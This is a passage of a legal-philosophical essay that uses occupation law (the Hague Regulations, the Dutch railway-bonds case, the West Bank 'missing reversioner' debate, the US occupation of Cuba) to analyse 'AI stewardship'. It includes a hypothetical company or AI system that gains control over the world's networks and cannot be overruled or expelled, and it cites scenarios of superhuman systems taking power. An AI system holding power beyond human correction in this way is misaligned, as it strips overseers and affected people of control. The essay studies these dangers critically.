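# Occupation law as a model for AI stewardship when no sovereign is waiting to return

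## What occupation law expects of an occupant, and what an AI steward would be

Military occupation is a state's control, through its army, of territory that is not its own. The occupying state has to govern the territory temporarily without owning it, and a body of international law, most of it written between 1899 and 1949, limits what it may do to the people and institutions there. Few other rules deal so directly with power over people who never agreed to it, which makes occupation law a tempting model for AI stewardship. An "AI steward" here means a company, government, coalition or AI system that holds decisive power through advanced artificial intelligence and claims to hold it for the benefit of others.

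Occupation law assumes that a government controlled the territory before the army arrived and will take control back. Lawyers call that government the reversionary sovereign, or reversioner, after the property-law term for an interest that returns to its owner. An AI steward may have no such sovereign to return control to.

Suppose that an attack spreads through the software that runs power grids, banks and hospitals, and no government can stop it. One AI company can, because its newest system closes breaches faster than the attackers open them, so one ministry after another gives the company the access it asks for. The attack ends within months. The company can now read, halt or rewrite most of the networks these countries depend on, and none of them could expel it without bringing down its own power grid. Its chief executive announces that the company never wanted this position, holds it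 for everyone, and will give it up once the danger has passed. Nobody has settled what the company may change in the meantime, who decides that the danger has passed, or who would then receive the company's power. The same questions would arise if a government held this position. A general who occupies a province would find some answer to each of them in a treaty or in the practice around it.

Real institutions already use language a little like that chief executive's. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that each company or country racing to build general AI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, believes it will be the best steward of the power that follows. He also quotes OpenAI's charter, which gives the company's goal as "artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity". Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone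 from building such systems, so his account of his opponents' motives should be treated with some caution. The charter's words are OpenAI's own, but the goal they state falls well short of a claim to rule.

### Human institutions and AI systems as stewards

If the steward is a human institution, such as a board, a cabinet or a council of allied governments, people make the decisions, use the AI as a tool and can give the order to stop. If the steward is an AI system, its own decisions settle what happens and no person can overrule them. Aguirre treats both as dangers. In the first case, a handful of giant companies absorb social and economic activity, then either take over governments or come under their control. In the second, people grant power to superhuman systems, or the systems take it. He expects the first to turn into the second, because he thinks general AI will absorb the power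 its owners hoped to gain from it. His forecast is contestable, but a board that approves whatever its system recommends is already somewhere between the two kinds of steward.

A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and a state answers to other states, but an AI system can do none of this in its own right. In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) points out that legal systems have long given personhood to non-human entities, especially corporations. Some reasons for doing so are practical, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and others rest on moral worth and autonomy. He finds that neither kind of reason yet justifies personhood for AI. If he is right, an AI system that governed the world's networks would owe no legal duties. Those duties would stay with whoever built or ran it, who in this scenario can no longer make it do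 anything.

### The rules on occupation

Articles 42 to 56 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, an annex to a treaty on land warfare, still form the core of the law. Under Article 42, territory is occupied only where a hostile army actually exercises authority. *Occupation Courts, Jus ad Bellum, and Non-State Actors*, by the legal philosopher Alejandro Chehtman (2013), explains that international courts ask whether the army can substitute its own authority for that of a government that can no longer function in public. The test does not depend on whether the war is just, so an army that comes to liberate has the same duties as one that comes to plunder, as long as the territory's own government has not consented to its presence. For the company in the scene, the equivalent test would depend on its access to the networks, whatever its chief executive had announced.

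Consent complicates the comparison, since the ministries let the company in. Older writers called an occupation "pacific" when a state agreed to a foreign army's presence or at least acquiesced in it. According to the notes in *Unearthing the Problematic Terrain of Prolonged Occupation* (Arai-Takahashi, 2019), pacific occupation rested on the same two assumptions as wartime occupation, that sovereignty does not pass and that the arrangement is essentially provisional. An invitation would thus change how the occupant arrived but not those two limits.

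Article 43 requires the occupant to restore and ensure public order as far as possible, while "respecting, unless absolutely prevented, the laws in force in the country". The usual English text has public order "and safety", but the authentic French has *la vie publique*, which is closer to civil life and considerably wider. So the occupant has a duty to govern. Chehtman cites the view that the drafters feared an army that would stand by while anarchy paralysed the population. The occupant must also govern with the laws it found, though in practice lawyers allow it to legislate for the security of its own forces, repeal laws that conflict with the laws of war, and make some rules for the inhabitants' benefit.

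The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 added protections that belong to individuals. It covers both partial and total occupation, even when the occupation meets no armed resistance. Under Article 47, protected people keep the convention's benefits even if the territory's institutions change or the occupant annexes it. Article 64 repeats the rule of restraint for criminal law.

An occupant does not gain title to a country by controlling it, however complete the control or however many years it lasts. This was not always the law. In *United States v. Rice* (1819) the American Supreme Court held that the British, who had captured the port of Castine in the War of 1812, could exercise "the fullest rights of sovereignty" there for as long as they held it. The German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter separated occupation from conquest in 1844, and in 1865 the Italian Pasquale Fiore added that an occupant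 had to leave the nation's public order largely as it was. The Hague conference of 1899 adopted something close to Fiore's view. Robert Kolb, a Geneva professor of international law, applies the principle to treaties in the Lieber Institute's *An Occupying Power’s Authority to Conclude Treaties for Occupied Territories* (2026). He describes the occupant's powers as functional, limited and temporary. The occupant may make agreements in its own name about the administration of the territory, which lapse at the latest when the occupation ends, but it may not sign a treaty in the name of the state it occupies.

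### Holding a thing for somebody else

The chief executive's promise to hold power "for everyone" resembles a trust. In an ordinary trust, one person, the settlor, gives property to another, the trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for the benefit of a third, the beneficiary. The settlor's instructions determine what the trustee may do, and the beneficiary can sue a trustee who ignores them.

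Occupation resembles a trust, but it has no settlor, because the army took the territory, and the occupant owes duties to both the absent government and the inhabitants. Allan Gerson still drew on the analogy in 1973, when he proposed the idea of a "trustee-occupant" for the West Bank. John Alumbaugh, a US Army lawyer, prefers bailment in his thesis, *The Humanitarian Bailment of Foreign Possessed Territories*. In a bailment, one person looks after goods that their owner will want back. He chose this model so that military lawyers could find the right rules for any foreign-held territory, whether the army had entered by permission or by force.

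A self-appointed AI steward has trouble with the first element. People can declare themselves trustees only of what they already own. In the scene, the ministries gave the company passwords one at a time to stop an attack, but nobody gave it decisive power over the world's networks.

### What an absent government does: a German ordinance in the Netherlands

Although the displaced government has lost the territory, the limits on the occupant depend on it in five ways. It prevents the occupant from acquiring title. Its laws are the baseline against which others judge the occupant's changes. Its return marks the end of the occupation. Once back, it reviews what the occupant did. Throughout, it can protest and claim redress. These roles are easiest to see in a single decree, such as the one in the case of four American railway bonds.

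Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers moved to England three days later, the army surrendered on the 14th, and Hitler put the country under a Reichskommissar with power to legislate by ordinance. In August 1941 the Reichskommissar's Ordinance 148/41 compelled Jewish residents to deposit their cash and securities with an office in Amsterdam that the Germans had named after a respected bank, Lippmann, Rosenthal & Co. Among the deposits were four bonds of $1,000 each. German officials sold them on the Paris black market in late 1943; a Swiss firm acquired them; and early in 1947 Verdun Archimedes, of San Francisco, bought them at a discount. American officials caught him before his next trip, he had to deposit the bonds with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Dutch state sued for them. The facts come from the trial judgment, the Southern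 District of New York's *State of the Netherlands v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1951), which the Dutch lost, and from the appeal, the Second Circuit's *State of the Netherlands v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (1953), which they won. (The appeal judges date the ordinance to April; the trial court's fuller chronology has August.)

Occupation law first denies the occupant title to the territory. Because a Dutch government still existed and the United States still recognised it, Germany was only an administrator in the Netherlands, and the ordinance was an administrator's act. American courts do not normally question what a foreign government does to property inside its own territory, a rule the Southern District restated. If the invasion had made Germany the sovereign, Archimedes could have argued that the owners had lost their bonds to their own lawful government, and a New York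 judge would have had a respectable reason not to question the loss.

The baseline was Dutch law in May 1940, under which the four owners had the same rights to their bonds as any other bondholder. The ordinance clearly violated that baseline, since nothing "absolutely prevented" the Germans from leaving the bonds alone, and Article 46 of the Hague Regulations forbids an occupant to confiscate private property. But an occupant can also undermine existing law without repealing it. From January 1943 the Amsterdam office merged its depositors' accounts into one collective account and stopped recording what belonged to whom.

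The two American courts disagreed over whether an absent government can keep changing the baseline. On 24 May 1940 the Dutch government in London had issued Royal Decree A-1, which gave the state title to claims and securities that belonged to residents of the Netherlands and could be sold abroad. The state could use this title only "for the conservation of the rights of the former owners". In trust terms, the state had made itself trustee and the owners its beneficiaries, without consulting the owners, who were in no position to reply. At trial, Judge Goddard refused to apply the decree inside occupied territory. He called it an instrument of economic warfare that would have unsettled every ordinary sale of securities there. He added that the United States treated the decrees of absent governments as null in the areas its own army occupied, and could hardly apply another rule to Germany.

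On appeal, Judge Clark applied a different test. An absent government's law has no effect if it interferes with something the occupant is entitled to do, but hostility to the occupant alone does not invalidate it. Since no occupant may confiscate private property, a decree that hindered confiscation did not interfere with Germany's legitimate rule. Courts in Belgium, Norway, Poland and the Netherlands had upheld such legislation, and the judges found only one contrary ruling, from Greece. Clark's test seems better, because the occupant keeps every power the law gives it and loses only the benefit of its own violations. But the test requires a government that still exists and can issue the decree.

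The treaties hardly set an end point for occupation. Arai-Takahashi found in the drafting records that the framers assumed occupation would be provisional; even those who argued for "transformative" occupation in 1949 do not seem to have expected it to last decades. Several occupations had nonetheless lasted that long by 1977, and some lawyers now argue that nothing in the law of war forbids it. The Dutch occupation ended when the Germans left and the government came home. Other exiles had announced in advance that occupation measures would end this way. The Czechoslovak interior minister promised that the anti-Jewish decrees would "not last one minute longer than the war", according to JTA's *Czechoslovakian Government Pledges Anti-Jewish Laws Will Be Automatically Annulled*. For the four bonds, the end of the occupation came too late to help by itself. By 1945 they had already left the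 country, as Goddard pointed out, and the returning government's laws did not reach them.

The returning government then reviews the occupant's acts. Under the doctrine of postliminium (*jus postliminii*), the earlier legal position is restored once an occupation or war has ended. The Dutch prepared for this before liberation. Their Decree E 93 of September 1944, which the postwar case *Bedrijfsgroep Bouw- en Aardewerkambachten v Vonck* concerned, sorted the German ordinances into four groups and treated the anti-Jewish ones as never having been valid. The ordinances had to be sorted because, over five years, they had also governed rents, rations and traffic. The Czechoslovak minister likewise planned to keep wartime laws that did not conflict with the constitution for a transition period, "to avoid complete chaos".

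In 1942, during the German occupation, the Dutch Supreme Court held that Article 43 gave judges who stayed in office no power to test the occupant's measures against Dutch law. The exiled government responded with an emergency decree in December 1944 that suspended all appeals to the court, and the ban lasted until September 1945. An institution that keeps working under a stronger power may judge that power poorly, which is much of the reason later review by someone who was out of its reach is valuable.

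Protest against an occupant's acts can start at once. In January 1942 the occupied countries' representatives in London issued *The Declaration of St James's Palace on Punishment for War Crimes* (1942), which recalled that the Hague convention does not permit an occupant to disregard the laws in force or overthrow national institutions. On 5 January 1943, seventeen governments and the French National Committee published a warning to buyers, especially in neutral countries. In the State Department's text of the *Inter-Allied Declaration Against Acts of Dispossession* (1943), they reserve the right to declare invalid any transfer of property from territory under enemy control. The warning covers open looting and also deals "apparently legal in form", even those presented as voluntary. Official notes to the declaration extend it to places under indirect control, such as the former unoccupied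 zone of France.

The declaration invalidated nothing by itself, and those who issued it knew that much property would never come back. When a member of parliament asked the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, to warn people in occupied countries of this, he pointed to the declaration's promise to do the utmost (Hansard 1943). Still, the Germans sold the four bonds months after the declaration, so later buyers could not easily plead surprise. The Second Circuit held that Archimedes had shown "willful ignorance" of where the bonds came from and had also broken wartime freezing orders. In January 1953, more than eleven years after the ordinance, the court awarded the bonds to the Dutch state, which recovered them from an American bank with the help of American regulations.

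### Whose interests these rules protect

Critics of the law of occupation say that it began as a bargain between state elites, and the history largely supports them. At Brussels in 1874 and The Hague in 1899, governments that expected to occupy territory negotiated with governments that expected to lose it temporarily. They agreed that a state should not cease to exist because it lost a campaign. Rules that preserved the occupied territory's laws and public property also preserved the ousted government's hold on its population, and protected it against subjects who might use the war to break away. The bargain covered only states that Europeans recognised as sovereign. Elsewhere, "occupation" remained a way to acquire land.

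A baseline can also be bad. When Russia occupied Bulgaria in 1877 and 1878, it quickly reorganised the local administration. The Russian jurist Fedor de Martens defended this by arguing that the population had suffered under the old regime for centuries, and that rules meant to benefit the inhabitants should not apply where they would only do harm. The argument has some force, but any occupant with a programme could make it, and so could a steward with plans for improving the world.

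International law has since moved, as Alumbaugh puts it, from regulating governing elites towards concern for individuals and peoples. On that later view, some of the absent government's jobs matter more than others to the people it left behind. Blocking the occupant from taking title serves them directly. Kolb ties this to self-determination, since long-term political choices belong to the local people, who can make them freely only after the occupant has gone. Setting an end point for the occupation serves them for the same reason, provided whoever returns lets them choose. Keeping the old law as a baseline protects them as well as that law did, which was well for the Dutch owners of 1940 and, if de Martens was right, badly for the Bulgarians.

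Review and redress depend on the returning government passing on what it recovers. In the trial judgment, Goddard worried that if the Dutch state won on the strength of Decree A-1, American courts might never ask who the present owners were, and heirs or creditors could lose out. The appeal judges preferred to rely on the state's duty to conserve the owners' rights rather than make American courts untangle each claim. Neither view was unreasonable, and fewer than one in five Dutch Jews had survived to make a claim in person. Wouter Veraart (2025), in *1952 as a Turning Point*, finds that the general restitution policies of the postwar years achieved some of their aims but had a range of problems, and that around 1952 the emphasis moved from individual property rights to political and collective settlements. A reversioner does not guarantee justice for the inhabitants, but the Dutch owners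 and their heirs would have been worse off without the imperfect one they had.

### Three parts that the AI case may lack

No published work seems to develop the comparison between occupation and AI stewardship at any length. Misaki Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* treats a superintelligent system as a form of government over people. One of its cases is the singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top, but Inoue draws on Aristotle rather than the law of war. Chesterman writes about personhood, and Alumbaugh's work on bailment does not concern AI. Chehtman comes close. He argues that armed groups in internal wars, which the law of occupation does not cover, should have the same powers as states over territory they really control, at least where criminal courts are concerned. A company with decisive power would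 also be a non-state holder, but he was not writing about companies. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to combine occupation law, trust law and writing on AI, all of which were developed to answer other questions, and the argument is most likely to fail where they are combined.

The AI case may lack a prior holder of the power. When Germany occupied the Netherlands, it took over functions that a Dutch government had exercised the week before. A ministry could already do some of what the company in the scene can do, such as switching off a grid. But the ability to do it everywhere at once may never have belonged to anybody. In that case, no earlier title would prevent the company from acquiring its own, and no earlier law governing that power would serve as a baseline.

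An AI steward may also have no one to hand control to. The Dutch under German occupation knew that their government in London would return, and that government sorted the occupier's decrees into four groups. Humanity as a whole has no such government to review a steward's decrees or take over from it. Without a recipient, the stewardship ends when the steward chooses, if it ever does.

The remaining part is an enforcer, independent of the steward, that can make it keep its limits. The bonds were returned because the United States was beyond Germany's reach in 1943 and had a working court in 1953. A steward with decisive power is by definition stronger than the states that might enforce its limits, although it may not have been when it made its promise.

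The claim that an occupied territory had no rightful prior sovereign has already been made in court and in diplomacy. In the late 1960s the Israeli lawyer Yehuda Blum argued that Jordan had never held valid title to the West Bank, so the rules that protect a displaced sovereign had nothing to protect there.

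## The argument that limits lapse when no sovereign was displaced

Blum developed this argument while writing about a lawyers' strike. After Israel took the West Bank from Jordan in June 1967, Arab lawyers there stopped appearing in court. In October the Israeli commander issued Order No. 145, which let Israeli advocates represent clients in the territory for six months, regardless of existing law. In February 1968, magistrates in Hebron and Bethlehem ruled on disputes about the order. The Hebron magistrate objected that legislation needs continuity and stability, which a six-month order lacked. The laws in force, which Article 43 of the Hague Regulations protects, were largely those of Jordan, which had held the territory for nineteen years.

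Yehuda Blum (1968), in *The Missing Reversioner*, used these rulings to ask whether Jordan had ever been entitled to make law there. He was a young lecturer at the Hebrew University at the time, and the core of his answer takes up one paragraph of a 23-page article. It has four steps:

1. Transjordan, as Jordan was then called, invaded the West Bank unlawfully in May 1948 and annexed it in 1950. Jordan was therefore at most an occupant itself.
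2. The law of occupation assumes that an army has ousted a legitimate sovereign and has no better claim than that sovereign to the land. Some of its rules exist to keep the ousted sovereign's right of return alive.
3. Where the ousted state was never sovereign, those rules have nothing to protect, so they do not apply.
4. Rules that protect the humanitarian rights of the population apply all the same.

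In a footnote, Blum went further. Courts usually decide title to territory by comparing claims, he wrote, as the International Court of Justice did in 1953 when Britain and France disputed the Minquiers and Ecrehos islets in the Channel. He thought no state had a claim to the West Bank equal to Israel's, so Israel's possession might be "virtually indistinguishable from an absolute title", valid against the whole world. He thought the same held for Gaza, but said he could not explore the matter further in the article.

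Without the footnote, the argument is fairly modest. Blum did not deny that an occupation existed, and he treated the humanitarian rules as binding law. He did not say which rules counted as humanitarian. David Kretzmer, a scholar of occupation law, infers in *The West Bank as Occupied Territory* (2026) that Blum mainly had Article 43 in mind.

### What Israeli officials made of it

Israeli officials had at first taken a different position. In July 1967 Meir Shamgar, then the army's chief lawyer, told a parliamentary committee that the guiding rules were the Hague Regulations and the Fourth Geneva Convention. Accordingly, Article 35 of an order of 11 August required the military courts to observe the convention in judicial proceedings and gave it precedence wherever it conflicted with the order. On 29 December the commander repealed Article 35.

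A later Israeli commentator, Beni Rubin, attributed the repeal to Blum's article. The article came too late to have caused it, because it discussed rulings from February 1968 and appeared that July, though Blum may have put the argument to officials earlier. *The False Premise Sustaining Israel's West Bank Claim* (Kattan, 2019) connects the repeal with a decision to stay in the territories, which would make the legal theory a justification for that decision rather than the reason for it. The published record does not settle whether the theory or the decision came first.

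By 1971 Shamgar was Attorney General and had adopted Blum's reasoning. In *The Observance of International Law in the Administered Territories*, Shamgar (1971) argued that limits on military government presuppose a legitimate sovereign whom the army has ousted. Without that condition, he wrote, France would have had to govern Alsace-Lorraine as an occupant until the peace treaty after the First World War. The example helps his argument less than it seems to, because France was recovering provinces it had lost in 1871. He called the territories *sui generis*, in a class of their own, and concluded that the Geneva Convention did not apply to them. The government had nevertheless decided to follow the convention's humanitarian provisions in practice.

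Blum had left the humanitarian provisions in place as law. Under Shamgar's version, Israel observed them by choice and could stop without breaking any obligation. Shamgar could point to real restraint, since residents could petition Israel's High Court against the army, which he said no other occupant had allowed. But he did not list the provisions he regarded as humanitarian, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which reprints his article for students, asks them whether the convention contains any other kind.

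The lack of a list mattered by the end of the decade. Article 49 of the convention forbids an occupant from transferring its own civilians into occupied territory. Israel's Likud government, which encouraged settlement, claimed that this ban protected only a legitimate sovereign and so did not protect Jordan. Blum, by then Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in March 1979 that the Israeli villages were there "as of right".

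In 2012 a committee under Edmond Levy, a retired Supreme Court judge, abandoned the distinction between kinds of rule. According to *The Astro-Nomos*, by Orna Ben-Naftali and Rafi Reznik, it concluded that the West Bank was not occupied, that the settlements were lawful and that Israel had a valid claim to sovereignty. Levy had taken a similar view in 2005, when he was the only one of eleven judges to side with settlers who opposed the withdrawal from Gaza, partly because he thought no recognised sovereign had preceded Israel there. The government never formally adopted the report. Ben-Naftali and Reznik, who criticise the report harshly, suspect that Israel could already achieve much the same through more orthodox legal arguments. In June 2023, however, the Cabinet Secretary also denied that the West Bank was occupied, in a letter defending the government's plans for unauthorised outposts.

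The baseline that Order No. 145 disturbed is still in dispute. In February 2026 Israel's Security Cabinet approved measures to let Israelis buy land in the West Bank. According to an Anadolu agency report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (2026), the measures in effect repealed Jordanian land laws. Experts interviewed by Anadolu objected that an occupant may suspend a law by military order but needs sovereignty to abolish one.

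### Whether anyone else had a claim

Blum's claim that Jordan was not sovereign in the West Bank has held up better than the rest of his argument. By Shamgar's count, only Britain and Pakistan recognised the annexation, and the 1949 armistice agreement stated that its lines did not prejudice either side's claims. Israel's Supreme Court accepted that Jordan had not been sovereign, and Kretzmer is willing to assume it. Kattan disagrees. Jordan united the two banks in 1950, after elections in which each returned twenty members of parliament, and without prejudice to a final settlement for Palestine. It later reached an understanding with the Arab League that it and Egypt held the West Bank and Gaza "in trust" for the Palestinians. This is a good answer to the charge of simple conquest, but it also supports Blum's claim about sovereignty, since a state that holds land in trust for others does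 not claim it as its own.

Blum's argument runs into trouble when it moves from Jordan's weak title to Israel's strong one. He agreed that the West Bank was not ownerless in 1967, and he listed six theories about who held sovereignty over territory under a League of Nations mandate, the arrangement by which Britain had governed Palestine on the inhabitants' behalf. One of the six gave sovereignty to the inhabitants, yet Blum compared only the claims of states. To include the inhabitants, he would have needed to explain in the footnote why their claim was weaker than Israel's, and he gave no reason.

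Kretzmer argues that the Palestinians should have come first. The League of Nations Covenant had provisionally recognised communities formerly under Turkish rule as independent nations, so when a mandate over one of them ended, its people were entitled to decide their future, whether or not they already had a government. Kattan shows that some bodies also claimed to speak for the Palestinians. On 1 October 1948 an All-Palestine Government declared independence from Gaza; it issued 14,000 passports, and seven states recognised it. The Palestine Liberation Organization was founded in East Jerusalem in 1964, three years before the 1967 war. Neither body amounted to a government in exile like the Dutch one in 1940. The All-Palestine Government claimed the whole of Palestine while other armies controlled it, and until 1988 the PLO's claim included the land that had become Israel.

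How firmly that right was established in law in June 1967 is open to debate. According to Kattan, the International Court of Justice has since dated its emergence as customary law to between 1965 and 1968. Blum was therefore writing while the rule was still forming, and has a better excuse than those who repeated the argument in 1979 or 2012.

The *Israel Law Review* chose Blum's article as one of five with a lasting influence and asked Eyal Benvenisti, a leading scholar of occupation law, to comment on it. Benvenisti published his criticism there and, in nearly identical words, in an American journal in 2017. Blum (2018) defended his position in *The Status of Judea and Samaria Revisited*, calling the criticism "a frontal attack" and citing respected jurists who had written on title to the territories in the first years after the war, among them Elihu Lauterpacht, Julius Stone and Stephen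 Schwebel, later president of the International Court of Justice. In 1970 Schwebel argued that a state which takes territory in self-defence has a better title than a prior holder who had seized it unlawfully. If he was right, Israel had a better claim than Jordan, but that would establish little about the people who lived there, who had not seized the territory.

Other writers have looked for a stronger title in the Mandate itself. Eugene Rostow, a former dean of Yale Law School who had served in the State Department under President Johnson, argued from 1979 that only land taken from another sovereign state could be occupied, so neither the Hague Regulations nor the convention applied. He also reasoned that a trust survives the resignation of its trustee, so the Mandate had never ended in the parts of Palestine where no state arose, and Jews kept a right to settle there. In an interview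 with Sarah Haetzni-Cohen, the law professor Eugene Kontorovich claims that Israel had been sovereign over the whole area since 1948 and merely renewed its control in 1967, which would make Israel itself the returning sovereign.

Kretzmer replies to Rostow that the Mandate, including Britain's obligation to encourage Jewish settlement, ended when Britain left in May 1948 with the General Assembly's approval. He then accepts, for the sake of argument, Rostow's claim that the trust survived. The covenant made the well-being of all the inhabitants a trust, and the Jewish inhabitants have since gained their state. The remaining beneficiaries would be the Palestinians, and Israel would be the trustee.

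Israel's current position before international courts is more cautious than Blum's footnote. The State of Israel (2024), in *Israel's challenge to the jurisdiction of the Court*, told the International Criminal Court that sovereignty over the territory was "indeterminate" and that the parties had agreed to settle their competing claims by negotiation. It also argued that no state's recognised sovereignty had covered the West Bank or Gaza when it took control, and it kept its old position that occupation law does not apply there of its own force. The jurisdiction argument deserves separate consideration, because a criminal court whose powers depend on a state's territory has reason to ask whose territory it is. Israel accepted that a court's lack of jurisdiction does not release a state from its obligations. Pre-trial judges rejected the challenge in November 2024, and the appeal that followed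 concerned which states may bring such a challenge and when. Indeterminate title is a poor basis for new settlements, since it leaves every claim open, including Israel's.

### Whether the protections can be divided

Blum's division of the rules depends on showing that some of them serve only the absent sovereign. The bargain between governments behind the Hague Regulations gives this view some support. Article 55, for instance, makes the occupant only an administrator of land and forests that belong to the hostile state. If that state had no right to them, one could reasonably ask whom the rule protects.

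In the Ha'etzni case, Israel's Supreme Court heard Blum's argument from a man on trial before a military court in the West Bank, partly for breaking Jordan's criminal code. His lawyer argued that because Jordan had never been the legitimate sovereign, its laws were void, and so was the commander's proclamation that they would remain in force. The court agreed about Jordan but rejected his conclusion. Justice Landau wrote that the commander's right and duty to maintain public order for the good of the residents was separate from the question of sovereignty, and he based that duty on Article 43.

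This is awkward for Blum, because Article 43 is the rule most likely to exist only for the benefit of a sovereign entitled to return, and the court applied it without one. The court had practical reasons to apply it, since people in Hebron had arranged their contracts, marriages and land sales under the existing law and needed it to continue whether or not Jordan had been entitled to make it. Article 43 also gives the army its authority to govern. Government lawyers have regularly relied on the law of occupation to defend the army's actions before the Israeli court, while telling international bodies that it applies only as a matter of policy. If that law lapsed, the commander would lose the powers it gives him as well as the limits it sets.

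The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is harder to divide into humanitarian rules and the rest than the Hague Regulations are, because its benefits survive annexation under Article 47. Blum wrote that this article "probably" implied the humanitarian rules could be separated, since protection that survives annexation must be independent of the sovereign's rights. Benvenisti replied that the article supports the opposite conclusion, because it gives protected people every benefit of the convention, including any that might also suit a government, and the whole convention is about protecting civilians.

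Benvenisti's argument is stronger. Blum was right that civilians' protection does not depend on the sovereign, but that is a reason to keep all of it when the sovereign is missing. The ban on settlement, for example, preserves territory for a returning state, but it also spares the inhabitants from competing for land and water with settlers protected by an army. That second purpose remains when no state is waiting to return. Benvenisti's reply is weaker for the Hague Regulations, which have no equivalent of Article 47 and contain some rules, like Article 55, that are mainly about states.

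Shamgar's other argument concerned whether the convention applied at all. The first paragraph of its Article 2 covers any armed conflict between two or more of its parties. The second says that the convention "shall also apply" to occupation of a party's territory, even where nobody resists. Israel read the second paragraph as a condition for every occupation, which would exclude land that did not belong to Jordan. The International Court of Justice rejected this reading in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the West Bank. Israel and Jordan were both parties and had fought a war, which was enough under the first paragraph. The second paragraph added bloodless occupations, such as Germany's takeover of Denmark in 1940, without narrowing the first. The word "also" favours the court's reading, and so does the treaty's purpose of protecting civilians, who need protection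 from a foreign army whoever used to govern them.

### Gerson's trustee-occupant

Gerson's "trustee-occupant" is a middle position between Blum, who thought part of the law had lapsed, and his critics, who thought all of it applied. A trustee-occupant holds territory that had no legitimate sovereign on behalf of the people who live there. Gerson did not think the status suited every territory that Israel had taken in 1967. In an article on oil drilling in the Gulf of Suez, where Egypt's sovereignty over the Sinai was not in doubt, he called Israel a belligerent occupant. *Remarks of Allan Gerson* (Gerson, 1978), from a debate on settlements and oil, cites this article and the one on the trustee-occupant.

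A belligerent occupant has to leave the old laws alone because they belong to a sovereign who is coming back. A trustee-occupant holds the territory in trust for its inhabitants, with no returning sovereign to satisfy, so it could change the laws where that served the inhabitants. It could replace an election law that excluded women, or reform a land registry, without having to plead military necessity. It still could not annex the territory, treat public land as its own, or use its position to benefit its own citizens at the inhabitants' expense. Settlement would be hard to justify on those terms, and Gerson himself wrote of "creeping annexation". Howard Levie's review of Gerson's 1978 book, *Israel, the West Bank and International Law*, describes how Israeli buyers had acquired Arab land through local "straw men", and how the government made such purchases official policy in 1973.

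Trusteeship is an attractive compromise, and it fits the Arab League's understanding with Jordan surprisingly well. But a reforming trustee has more power than an occupant who must leave things alone, and the beneficiaries are no better able to stop it. De Martens could have used the same status to defend Russia's changes in Bulgaria. The trust also has to end in a transfer to someone. According to Levie, Gerson thought Jordan's interest in the West Bank would persist and that the PLO's coming to power there would be an unacceptable risk to world peace. He may have been right about the PLO of 1978, but a trustee who may reject the beneficiaries' candidate on such grounds can delay the transfer for a long time.

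### Limits owed to people, and who decides

The dispute depends on whether a limit on power is owed to the displaced ruler or to the people now under that power, a distinction that applies well beyond the West Bank. If the limit is owed only to the ruler, Blum's reasoning works, and the limit lapses when there was no legitimate ruler. If it is owed to the people, the ruler's bad title is irrelevant, because the people are still there. Most of the important rules of occupation are owed at least partly to the people, so the lack of a sovereign entitled to return removes less of occupation law than Blum's successors claimed.

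An AI steward could make a similar argument. The company in the earlier scene might say that no ministry had ever been able to halt every network at once, so the company had displaced nobody and owed nothing to a predecessor. Even if that is true, a patient whose hospital records the company can now read still has a claim to privacy, because her claim never depended on the health ministry's title to the hospital.

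The other difficulty is who gets to decide whether a reversioner exists. In the Minquiers and Ecrehos case, Britain and France asked a court to compare their claims. In the West Bank, the occupying government compared the claims itself, found its own the strongest, and then decided which rules still applied. Whether or not its lawyers were sincere, each step from 1967 to 2012 left fewer binding limits on the government they advised. The Red Cross's commentary on the Geneva Conventions warns that if protection depended on the old ruler's title, any occupant could avoid its duties by disputing that title. Few occupants accept that the law applies, and they often deny the occupation or claim sovereignty instead, according to the publisher's summary of *The Law and Politics of Belligerent Occupation* (2025).

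The factual test in Article 42 partly avoids this problem, because outsiders can check whether an army exercises authority without deciding who owned the land. A similar test of an AI steward's access would establish when its limits begin, but not who takes over or when the stewardship ends, and it could last for decades, as Israel's control of the West Bank has since 1967.

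## Three territories held with no sovereign to return to

Cuba, Germany and South West Africa show how a holder comes to leave a territory when no sovereign is entitled to return. The West Bank dispute cannot show this because Israel still controls the territory. In 1898 Spain gave up its title to Cuba without passing it to anyone. In 1945 the Allies removed Germany's last government and did not replace it. South West Africa, now Namibia, lost its colonial ruler after the First World War, and the international body supervising its new ruler was dissolved in 1946.

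### Cuba, 1899 to 1902

Cuban insurgents had been fighting Spain for three years when the American Congress resolved, on 20 April 1898, that the people of Cuba were by right free and independent and that the president should use force to make Spain leave. The resolution included an amendment by Senator Henry Teller of Colorado, which disclaimed any intention to exercise "sovereignty, jurisdiction or control" over the island except to pacify it, and promised to leave it to its people once that was done. No treaty contained the Teller Amendment, no foreign government had required it, and a later Congress could change it.

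Congress also avoided promising the island to anyone in particular. A Senate committee's draft had recognised the insurgents' Republic of Cuba as the lawful government, but Congress struck the words out after President McKinley warned that recognition would subject American conduct to the new government's "approval or disapproval". So in 1898 there was a candidate to receive control of Cuba, and the United States chose not to recognise it, partly to avoid answering to it.

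Under the peace treaty of December 1898, Spain ceded Puerto Rico and Guam to the United States but gave up its title to Cuba without naming a new owner. The United States agreed to meet an occupant's duties to protect life and property while it occupied Cuba. On 1 January 1899 General John Brooke took over from the Spanish governor in Havana. He kept the Spanish civil and criminal codes in force, subject to whatever changes "the interest of good government" might require, a much looser standard than Article 43's. His government reorganised the civil service, created a supreme court for the island and issued a postal code that repealed any Cuban law inconsistent with it. Brooke's successor, General Leonard Wood, organised a school system and made great progress against yellow fever.

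The postal code led to the best-known statement about the occupation. Charles Neely, an American, was the finance agent of the postal department in Havana. Prosecutors accused him of stealing more than $10,000 in public money in one complaint and $57,000 in stamps, cash and other property in another. He was in New York by then, and American law did not yet provide for sending him back. In June 1900 Congress passed an act that allowed extradition to foreign territory under American control, including for crimes already committed. Neely argued that the army had no right to be in Cuba because Congress had declared the Cubans independent, Spain had left and peace had returned. He said the military government was therefore interfering in a friendly country and its courts had no authority over him.

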